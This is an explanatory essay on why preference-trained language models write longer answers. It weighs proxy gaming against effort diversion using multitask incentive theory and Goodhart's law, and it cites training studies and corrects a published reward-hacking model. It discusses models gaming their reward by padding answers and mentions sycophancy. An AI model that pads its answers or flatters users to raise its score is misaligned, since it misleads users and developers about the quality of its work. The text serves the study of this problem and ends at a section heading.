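# Longer answers under preference training: effort diversion or ordinary proxy gaming?

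## What happens to answer length when a model is trained on preferences?

Language models usually give longer answers after preference training. In this training, people, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the model being trained learns to write the kind of answer that gets picked. The method is now a routine step in making chat assistants, and it generally makes answers more helpful. But answers often grow by more than the improvement in content seems to need. Researchers call this excess growth length inflation.

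Multitask incentive theory, from economics, might explain why answers get longer. It concerns a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. The worker puts effort into what the employer measures and pays for, and the unmeasured work suffers. Perhaps a language model in training does something similar, and adds words where it could have added substance. Or perhaps the score that guides the training has a flaw that happens to favour long texts, and nothing else gets worse as a result. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

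### The training method

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a model trained to predict text and trains it further on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model can already hold a conversation, and it serves as the reference policy. A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

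Next the developer collects preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that the judge preferred and an answer y⁻ that the judge rejected. On these pairs the developer fits a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number R(x, y). The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

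P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)]

This equals σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so only the difference between the two scores matters. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means that the first answer should win about 73% of the time. The developer chooses the reward model's weights so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

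L = − average over pairs of log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)).

The loss contains no information about why the judges preferred an answer. If preferred answers tend to be longer, scoring longer answers higher will reduce the loss, whether the judges cared about length itself or about something that long answers tend to have.

In the last stage the developer trains the policy π, starting from the reference policy π₀, to maximise

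average of R(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The constant λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange texts unlike any in the reward model's training data, which the reward model scores inaccurately.

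The exact solution to this problem is a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/λ), so a small reward for length can produce a strong preference for longer answers. Suppose the reward rises by 0.004 for every extra token (a word or piece of a word) and λ is 0.04. If two answers would otherwise earn the same reward but one is 20 tokens longer, the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one are e², or about 7.4, times what they were under the reference policy. Actual training may not reach this optimum, but it pushes in that direction.

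Developers can do the optimisation in several ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the current policy and raises the probability of those that score better than a helper network predicted. A clipping rule limits how much each update can gain from moving a probability too far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses no helper network. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and rates each by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy. Best-of-n selection leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

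### Longer answers after training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) took a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, a small open model, and trained it further with PPO on WebGPT, a set of about 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to open-ended questions. The average length of the model's answers rose from 100 tokens before PPO to 230 after.

Answers also grew, though less dramatically, with two other sources of preferences. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes served as the preferences, the average rose from 203 to 257 tokens; those answers were already close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow. On a set of dialogues in which a model had been instructed to write both the better and the worse reply, the average rose from 59 to 94, so the growth does not require human judgement. A stronger penalty does not reliably prevent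 it either. When Singhal and colleagues tripled λ from 0.04 to 0.12, the WebGPT answers stayed at 120 tokens, but the other two sets averaged 250 and 97, about the same as with the weaker penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues had already reported longer outputs in 2020, when they used human feedback to train models to summarise texts. Nakano and colleagues reported them too in 2021, in their work on WebGPT, a system that answers questions with the help of a web browser. According to Singhal and colleagues, this earlier work mostly dismissed the increase in length as an artefact of PPO. That explanation now looks weaker, because other researchers have also seen answers lengthen under DPO, which uses the same preference data as PPO but a different optimiser.

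### Do current models still do it?

Answers grew longer in a recent training run described by Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO in March 2026 or shortly before, using a recent open reward model to score the answers. They switched off the models' separate reasoning mode, so the counts below don't include long chains of thought. Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval are collections of chat prompts on which a judge model compares answers.

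| Model and test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,139 | 2,374 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 | 40.1 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 | 2,343 | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 | 50.2 | 53.5 |

Length at least doubled in every row. The proportional growth was about the same as on WebGPT, even though these experiments came more than two years after the Llama ones and used better models, a better reward model and a different optimiser.

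The pattern is much less clear in the assistants that companies deploy. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (January 2026), Borisov, Gröger and colleagues tested 76 of them. They wrote 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, such as a request for the largest planet in the solar system, and counted the characters that each model added beyond a minimal sufficient answer. They then averaged the median excess from three categories of prompt. The briefest model was GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, with an excess of about 23 characters. GPT-5.2, one of the newest in the test, was ninth briefest, with about 87.

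The paper describes a mildly upward trend in excess length over time, but the correlation between release date and excess length was only 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates. By the usual significance test, chance alone would produce a correlation that large more than one time in ten. The trend also varies across categories. On short factual questions, GPT-5 added a median of 8.5 characters, against 36 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Because the models differ in everything from size to training data, this comparison could not isolate the effect of preference training even if the trend were steeper.

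Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, found that answers to benchmark questions are getting longer. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) gives the rates from Epoch's 2025 analysis as roughly 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. These rates are weak evidence about preferences, because most benchmark questions have right answers, and models that work through a problem step by step will write more for reasons that have little to do with anyone's taste in answers.

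Meanwhile, at least one large developer has been trying to reduce length. OpenAI advertised shorter answers when it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT, on 5 May 2026 according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Press accounts differ on how much shorter: heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses* reports 26% fewer words and 36% fewer lines, while eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports 30.2% and 29.2%. Three weeks later OpenAI adjusted the model again, promising fewer overly long responses (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced more focused answers for paying users.

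In the most recent case, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to make it briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the average length of its answers on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters.

These findings are broadly consistent. Optimisation against a reward model still lengthens answers when nobody intervenes, and a company that hears complaints from users and pays for every token has good reason to intervene. The length of a deployed assistant's answers therefore reflects both the pressure towards longer answers and the developer's attempts to counter it, so the controlled training runs are better evidence about preference training.

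### Length and quality

None of this shows that the longer answers are worse. A longer answer may include a second example, a warning or a step that a shorter one omits, and a judge who prefers it may be right. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for length may be legitimate, because longer answers can contain more information.

The shortened GPT-6 Luna's HealthBench score, for example, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 even though OpenAI adjusts that score for length. On the harder questions, it fell from 27.2 to 22.8. Infobae reports that the new version also made more factual errors than the version released three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. OpenAI changed the tone in the same update, so the losses can't be attributed to brevity alone. Still, they suggest that the missing 12% was not all padding.

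In a best-of-n experiment by Singhal and colleagues, longer answers seem to have helped with technical questions and made little difference elsewhere. They had a model that had not yet been trained with PPO write eight answers to each question and kept the longest, so length served as the reward. Language models then judged these against the model's ordinary answers. The longest answers won 57% of the time on Stack Exchange questions, 48% on WebGPT and 52% on the dialogues, and the last two results don't differ reliably from an even split. The judges may have favored long answers, so even the 57% could overstate the benefit of length.

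The results for Qwen3-4B also show that we can infer very little about a change in quality from a change in length. The model's answers roughly doubled in length on one test, where its score rose by 19 points, and nearly tripled on the other, where its score fell by 6.

### Diversion or a flawed score?

So the growth in length is compatible with quite different explanations of what the training does. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer what is probably the most common one. Developers want to maximise an objective that nobody can observe directly, so they train on a proxy for it. A reward model reduces many human concerns to one number, which still reflects surface traits such as verbosity. Because these traits are easier to produce than better reasoning, optimisation makes them more likely.

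That is proxy gaming, because the policy raises its score through a feature that does not advance the true goal. The remark that length is easy to increase brings this account close to the economists' theory, but it leaves open whether the policy gives anything up. Effort diversion is the stronger claim that it does, and that quality ends up lower than if length had not been rewarded.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose training takes a model's answers from 100 to 230 tokens and the quality of their content from 6 to 7 on an ideal scale. Suppose the training is then repeated with a score that doesn't depend on length but is otherwise the same. If content quality again reaches 7, the extra tokens in the first run were useless but displaced nothing. If it reaches 8, the reward for length lowered quality by a point. The original run looks the same in both cases, with quality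 rising from 6 to 7.

Singhal and colleagues found that nearly all of the gain in reward on WebGPT came from the shift to longer answers. This result alone can't show that length crowded out other improvements, because the same pattern would appear if the reward model had provided little useful signal about content, in which case there was no improvement to crowd out.

The diversion account also requires a limited resource that length and quality both draw on. For a worker, that resource is time, since hours spent on one task are lost to another. A language model isn't limited by working hours, and it can in principle write an answer that is both longer and better. If lengthening comes at the expense of quality, something in the training must be scarce, perhaps the number of updates, the distance from the reference policy that the KL penalty allows, or the information about quality in the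 preference pairs.

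## What does the economic theory of multitask incentives predict?

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard version of the theory in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*. In their model, a principal wants work done and an agent does it. One of their examples is a teacher who divides her attention between the basic skills that standardised tests cover and things the tests miss, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The example comes from a debate at the time over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters thought the money would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out. In the model, either side can be right, depending on whether effort on one kind of teaching makes the other harder or easier.

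### How the agent chooses

The agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), and bears a private cost C(t). The cost is strictly convex, so, roughly, each further unit of effort is harder to supply than the last. The principal gets a benefit B(t) but can't see the efforts, only a noisy signal of each, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σᵢ². If nobody can measure task i, σᵢ² is infinite.

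The principal pays a fixed wage β plus αᵢ for each unit of signal i. This linear form is less arbitrary than it looks, because Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that it is the best form of pay when an agent works continuously and can watch the results build up. The agent also dislikes unpredictable pay, to a degree r. If the noise in each signal is independent of the others, the contract is worth this much to her:

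α₁t₁ + … + αₙtₙ + β − C(t) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + … + αₙ²σₙ²)

The last term, the charge for risk, depends on the contract and not on her effort, so she can ignore it when deciding how hard to work. She adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it earns:

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

Here Cᵢ is the marginal cost of task i, the extra cost of a little more effort on it. The condition holds for every task that gets any effort. It does not include the benefit B, so a task's value to the principal affects the agent's choice only to the extent that αᵢ reflects it.

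People may put some effort into a task even when it earns them no extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a teacher on a flat salary will encourage creative thinking until more of it would become a burden, which is where its marginal cost is zero.

### Substitutes and complements

Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on tested skills and t₂ her effort on higher-order thinking, for which the school has no measure and therefore pays nothing. Her two conditions are C₁ = α₁ and C₂ = 0. If the school raises α₁, she puts more into tested skills, and t₂ has to change so that C₂ stays at zero:

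C₁₂ dt₁ + C₂₂ dt₂ = 0, so dt₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂) dt₁

C₂₂ is the rate at which teaching higher-order thinking gets harder as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which it gets harder as she does more for the test. Convexity makes C₂₂ positive, so the sign of C₁₂ determines whether the unpaid work shrinks or grows.

If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. An hour of test preparation leaves the teacher with less energy and time, so she does less of the other work. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements. For example, drilling arithmetic might give her material for a discussion of how to solve problems, so paying for test scores would also produce more discussion. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which studies how to combine the outputs of several models, uses the same two definitions.

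For example, suppose the cost function is C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂. Then C₁₂ equals c, and the last two terms make the first units of teaching pleasant. The table shows what happens when the school raises α₁ from 0 to 0.3.

| C₁₂ | Effort on tested skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Best α₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 → 1.07 | 0.67 → 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 → 1.30 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.50 |
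| −0.5 (complements) | 2.00 → 2.40 | 2.00 → 2.20 | 0.86 |

The teacher puts more into tested skills in every row. Someone who saw only the test scores could not tell which row described her.

### How strong should the incentive be?

The last column of the table comes from the formula for the best weight on the measured task. The derivation starts from the joint gain of the school and the teacher, B(t) − C(t) − ½rα₁²σ₁². The joint gain excludes the fixed wage because the wage only moves money between them.

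Suppose that the school induces one small extra unit of effort on tested skills. It gains B₁, the marginal benefit of that effort, and it also gains or loses through the other task, by −B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. The extra unit costs the teacher C₁, which equals α₁. Her adjustment of t₂ costs her nothing at the margin because C₂ is zero. Finally, to obtain the extra unit the school has to raise α₁ by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and a higher α₁ exposes her to more risk. Setting gains equal to costs gives

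α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the net value of more effort on the test, including its effect on the rest of the teaching. The denominator reduces the incentive because tying pay to the test exposes the teacher to luck. It is larger when she is more averse to risk, when the test is noisier, and when she responds less to money. If the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the formula becomes B₁/(1 + rσ₁²C₁₁), the same as for a job with a single task.

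In the table, both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit of effort, and rσ₁² is 1. If higher-order thinking were worth 3 and the tasks were substitutes as in the top row, the best α₁ would be −0.29. The school should then pay the teacher less when her students do better on the test, even though it values good results. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this possibility.

The argument does not depend on risk aversion. With r = 0 the formula becomes α₁ = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, and the school should still pay less than B₁ if the tasks are substitutes. This makes the theory easier to apply to software, where a dislike of unpredictable pay is hard to make sense of.

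The case for weakening incentives on easily measured tasks does, however, depend on some competing task having no usable measure. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) considers a principal who has an unbiased signal of every task and an agent whose cost function is homogeneous of degree k, meaning that doubling all efforts multiplies the cost by 2ᵏ. The best linear contract then pays for each task at its true value divided by k, whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. So competition between tasks isn't by itself a reason to weaken the incentives on the easily measured ones.

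This advice about the best α₁ assumes a principal who knows the costs and benefits and sets pay accordingly. When a developer fits a reward model to preference pairs, the data determine the weight on length instead. The useful part of the theory for length inflation is therefore the agent's response, which follows from αᵢ = Cᵢ however badly the principal chose the weights.

### Fixed wages, and two ways to encourage unmeasured work

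In the extreme case, the agent doesn't mind how she divides her attention between the two tasks, so her cost depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂). The marginal cost is then the same for both tasks, so she will work on both only if α₁ = α₂, and otherwise only on the one that pays more.

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate their Proposition 1 with a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. She can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and a job with none of them is worth nothing to her. The best linear contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

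In the proof, a bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to give all his attention to speed, which makes the job worthless. With a penalty for punctuality, he gives speed no attention and also works less in total. With a fixed wage, he works for as long as he finds the work agreeable and doesn't care how he divides the time, so he is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. This fits the observation that contracts for home remodelling rarely reward timely completion, while contracts for commercial buildings, whose quality is easier to specify and monitor, often do. But the proposition depends on strong assumptions, above all that the tasks are perfect substitutes and that an indifferent contractor does as he is told. If the tasks compete less closely, the best bonus may be small but not zero.

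A principal can thus encourage unmeasured work in two ways. One is to pay for some measure of it, however poor. The other is to pay less for the work that competes with it, so the agent gives up less by doing the unmeasured work. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains why the second method is attractive when the principal can measure quantity perfectly. Suppose the principal has set the reward for quantity at exactly its value. If the principal lowers the reward slightly, they lose almost nothing from the drop in quantity, because the last unit was barely worth having, and they gain more from the improvement in quality. The gain depends on how closely the tasks compete. If the tasks are complements, lowering the reward for quantity makes quality worse.

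The principal can also restrict the competing activity directly, or give the measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) adds the option of hiring a manager who cares more than the firm does about the poorly measured side of the job. In the model, the manager is worse off when she departs from the allocation she prefers, much as the KL penalty lowers a policy's objective when it departs from the reference policy. This lets the firm keep strong incentives on the well-measured side without losing the poorly measured work.

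### Does the theory fit what people do?

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to several patterns in real contracts that their model would explain. Magazines and newspapers may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. In the electronic components industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force was how difficult the firm found measuring an individual's sales.

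These patterns in firms' contracts fit a theory in which firms fear that strong incentives will pull effort away from unmeasured work. But nobody observed the effort moving, and firms could have other reasons for preferring fixed pay. Prendergast (1999) gives more direct evidence on behaviour, reporting in a survey of the field that then-recent empirical work had illustrated such shifts towards paid activities.

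### Distorted measures

In the teacher example, the school has a fair measure of one task and no measure of the other. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studies a different problem, in which the measure doesn't match the principal's objective. In his model, the agent learns before acting how strongly effort will affect the measure on that occasion, and works hardest when that effect is largest, whether or not effort also does more for the principal's objective. Contracts based on such a measure generally fall short of the ideal even when the agent is indifferent to risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses a multitask model that treats this distortion as separate from the measure's noise.

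Holmström gives a very simple version. The principal values only effort e₁, but the available measure is x = e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is manipulation. His lecture also includes real cases, such as Atlanta, where an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test in 44 of 56 schools, and 178 teachers and principals had corrected their students' answers. Correcting answers raises scores without teaching the students anything, but it need not take much time away from teaching.

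Suppose that the agent's cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂², so that the two efforts don't interact. With a weight of α on the measure, the agent chooses e₁ = α and e₂ = α. At any given α, manipulation doesn't reduce the useful effort e₁, which would be α even if manipulation were impossible. But the principal also has to compensate the agent for the useless effort, so the principal's best response is to lower α from 1 to ½.

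This is proxy gaming without effort diversion. If C₁₂ were positive, the same measure would cause both gaming and diversion, because manipulation would make useful work more costly. The economic theory therefore allows either account of length inflation, depending on what one assumes about cost.

### Wang and Huang's application to AI training

Economists and computer scientists have compared reward functions to incentive pay for some years. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces the idea of the reward model as a contract to 2019 work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, which it describes as mostly conceptual. Wang and Huang (2026) offer a formal version of the multitask model for AI training in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, with length gaming as one of their examples.

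They describe the quality of an answer by N dimensions, such as accuracy or clarity, of which the evaluation covers only K. The AI system spends effort eᵢ on dimension i and achieves quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The efforts have to fit within a fixed total budget. The principal values each dimension at wᵢ > 0, and the evaluation gives each dimension that it covers a reward weight rᵢ > 0. Training leaves the system behaving as if it maximised v₁g₁(e₁) + … + v_N g_N(e_N), where the effective weights are

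vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers dimension i,
vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation rather than the principal's own values drives behaviour. (It has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty, and rᵢ has nothing to do with risk aversion.)

Wang and Huang prove that every dimension outside the evaluation gets less effort than the principal would choose for it. The core of the proof is sound. The ratio vᵢ/wᵢ equals 1 − λ for the uncovered dimensions and is higher for all the others, so when all dimensions draw on the same total effort, the uncovered ones get a smaller share than the principal would give them.

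They call this ratio the distortion index, Dᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ, and claim that a developer can compute it before deployment to predict which dimensions a system will overdo. They say that if the dimensions have the same production function, an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 means too little.

A small example shows that this is wrong. Take three dimensions that the principal values equally, w = (1, 1, 1), with g(e) = √e and λ = 0.5. The principal would give each a third of the effort. Let the evaluation reward dimension 1 at 1.2 and dimension 2 at 10, and leave dimension 3 uncovered. The effective weights are 1.1, 5.5 and 0.5, and because all the wᵢ are 1, these are also the indices. With a square-root function the effort on each dimension is proportional to the square of its effective weight, which gives the following shares:

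| Dimension | Reward weight | Index Dᵢ | Share of effort | Share the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.8% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10 | 5.5 | 95.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 | none | 0.5 | 0.8% | 33.3% |

Dimension 1 has an index above 1 and gets about a ninth of the effort it should. The opposite error occurs with reward weights of 0.9 and 0.1, where dimension 1 has an index of 0.95 and gets 62% of the effort.

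The mistake is to compare the index with 1. In the principal's ideal allocation, wᵢg′(eᵢ) equals μ, the value of one more unit of the budget, for every dimension. In the trained system, vᵢg′(eᵢ) equals a different number, μ*. Dimension i gets too much effort only if Dᵢ is greater than μ*/μ. In the table that ratio is about 3.25, because the large reward for dimension 2 leaves less effort for the other dimensions.

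If the indices differ and every dimension gets some effort, the dimension with the highest index gets too much effort and the one with the lowest gets too little. Length would therefore get too much effort if the reward model overvalued it more than any other dimension. That may well be true of some reward models, but an index above 1 for length doesn't establish it.

### Length as an example

In a brief passage on length gaming, Wang and Huang reason that evaluation scores rise with length while the principal values conciseness, so length has an index above 1 and the system produces too much of it.

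This contradicts their assumptions, which give every dimension a positive value. If the principal values conciseness, extra length has a negative value. Suppose this value is −0.5, the reward weight is 1, and λ = 0.5. The index is then −0.5, lower than the 0.5 of a dimension that the evaluation doesn't cover. A low index is supposed to mean neglect, so the formula predicts answers that are too short. Yet the effective weight on length is positive, at 0.25, so the system would lengthen its answers. Renaming the dimension "brevity" doesn't help, because its reward weight would then be negative, which the assumptions also exclude.

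The example can work with a small change. If the principal places a little value on length, say 0.1, the index is 5.5, and the agent will overdo length unless some other dimension has a comparably high index. This seems a reasonable description of many prompts, where a few more words help slightly and the reward model rewards them too much. But it requires the reward model to reward length itself, and the correlation between score and length used as evidence in the example doesn't establish that.

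Another difficulty is that a reward model returns a single number. Wang and Huang argue elsewhere in the paper that such a score is one dimension of feedback, however large the network that produces it. But their equations give each covered dimension its own reward weight, and their sycophancy example has separate weights for accuracy and user satisfaction. A single score that adds up many traits with the wrong weights is closer to Baker's distorted measure than to the teacher's test. The Atlanta case suggests that gaming a distorted measure may or may not displace useful work.

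Wang and Huang's model fixes the total effort budget, so more effort on one dimension has to mean less on the others. This makes all dimensions substitutes by assumption, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom left the sign of C₁₂ open and worked out the consequences of each case. Wang and Huang concede that effort on one dimension may also improve another, but maintain, without proof, that some under-investment would persist.

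The justification for the budget is that a system has finite computation when it writes an answer. This is unconvincing for length, because a model performs a round of computation for every token. An answer of 230 tokens involves more than twice as many rounds as an answer of 100. Writing more therefore increases the total computation instead of using up a fixed amount, at least until the answer reaches the developer's maximum length. A limit might still exist somewhere in training, but this argument doesn't identify it.

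It is also unclear how to measure λ. The paper proposes comparing a system's behaviour under evaluation with its behaviour when it isn't being evaluated. A model that has learned to write long answers will usually keep writing them when nobody is scoring them, so the comparison could suggest that evaluation has no influence.

Wang and Huang report no experiments. They list empirical validation as future work and suggest varying the budget, the number of covered dimensions and the reward weights. Their claim to unify length gaming with sycophancy and other failures therefore rests only on their model, which needs the corrections described above to cover length.

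*reward-lens* (2026), a library for inspecting reward models, includes a "distortion index" credited to Wang and Huang but computed differently. The library uses differences in reward to estimate how well a set of test pairs covers each quality dimension. It then divides each dimension's coverage by the highest coverage of any dimension and subtracts the result from 1. Neglected dimensions therefore get high values, whereas Wang and Huang's index gives them the lowest. The calculation also leaves out what each dimension is worth to the principal. If a reward model responded more strongly to length than to any other trait, *reward-lens* would give length a distortion of zero.

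## Which findings would separate effort diversion from ordinary proxy gaming?

Wang and Huang predict a loss of quality because they assume a fixed budget of effort. Most writing about flawed scores in machine learning makes no such assumption. It starts from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

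### Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms by which a measure can fail. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise. Answers with very high scores tend to have benefited from both good content and favorable noise, so they are worse than their scores suggest. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal normally move together, but acting on the proxy does nothing for the goal, as when a teacher simply changes the grades. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with its own aims exploits the metric.

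*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to illustrate two forms of Goodhart's law. In its example of extremal Goodhart, longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data. The reward model may then score longer answers higher without limit, although beyond some length the extra words no longer help. In its example of causal Goodhart, informative answers are both longer and better. The reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and the policy can then write longer answers that are no more informative. Both examples are hypothetical, but the paper mentions that trained policies in other experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

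In neither example does the policy have to give anything up.

### Why a fall in quality isn't enough

Gao and colleagues also measured what happens when training pushes a score too far. They let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. They then optimised a GPT-3-type policy against the small models and watched the large model's score, which they called the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves, with constants a and b that differ between the two methods:

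reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)
best-of-n selection: d(a − bd)

Both curves rise, peak and then fall. The models are now old, but the experiment is still a useful example of over-optimisation, in which a policy's true performance gets worse as its measured score improves.

A fall like this can have a simpler cause than the policy diverting effort away from quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. When the error follows a normal distribution, the Goodhart effect is weak. When the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. The highest scores then come mostly from large errors, and selecting harder for the score makes the result worse even though no resource has moved from one task to another. Gao and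 colleagues attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the policy had moved outside the range of the reward model's training data.

The regressional case is less clear-cut. For a goal X and independent noise Z, both normal, Gao and colleagues show that X rises by only a fraction of the rise in the proxy:

Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

They interpret this as optimisation power divided between the goal and the noise. Whether the two share a fixed budget depends on what stays the same when someone removes the noise. If training always stops after the same total rise in the score, removing the noise leaves more of that rise for the goal. If training stops when further reward no longer justifies the KL penalty, the goal may rise by the same amount with or without the noise.

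### A proxy result that does need shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) connects this literature with the economics literature. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The robot can reach any state s that satisfies C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases strictly in every attribute, so the attributes all draw on the same resources. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

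By their first theorem, if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out will be at its minimum. They prove this by supposing that one of these attributes is still above its minimum. The robot could then lower it slightly, which would relax the constraint, and use the slack to raise an attribute the objective includes. This would increase its score, so the original state couldn't have been final.

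The second theorem adds a condition, roughly that no attribute can keep growing without eventually making the state impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, the person's utility can end up below any given level if the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and value the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If the system maximises only revenue and engagement, each reaches about 7.1 and the other two fall to 0, for a total of 14.1. An equal division would give 5 each, or 20 in total. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, much like Gao and colleagues' gold score.

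The proof depends on the shared constraint. If each attribute had its own limit, lowering one would free nothing for the others, and the robot would have no reason to lower it. The model therefore supports the diversion account only for systems whose attributes compete. It also leaves some attributes out of the objective entirely, whereas in preference training a reward model usually gives some credit for content and perhaps too much for length.

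### What is effort for a language model?

If length and quality compete for a resource, tokens are one of a few candidates. Tokens become scarce only near the maximum length, where length would be the budget itself rather than one of the tasks competing for it.

Another candidate is capacity, the amount that a network of a given size can learn. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score was almost the same for both, and the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If the policies had been short of capacity, we would expect a smaller gap for the larger one. This is weak evidence because the experiment compared only two sizes and wasn't about length.

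Training steps are scarce if the developer stops before the policy has finished improving. Each update can change the policy by only a limited amount, and making answers longer may use up part of that amount. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so limiting the steps also limited the divergence.

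KL divergence is the most promising candidate for a measure of effort. Gao and colleagues describe it as a resource to be spent. When they varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. But reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection for similar gains, and a policy can move away from its starting point in ways that don't affect the reward. KL therefore seems to be a reasonable measure of effort within one optimization method but a poor one for comparing different methods.

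The usual training objective penalizes KL divergence but does not cap it, and the difference between a penalty and a cap matters.

### A worked example

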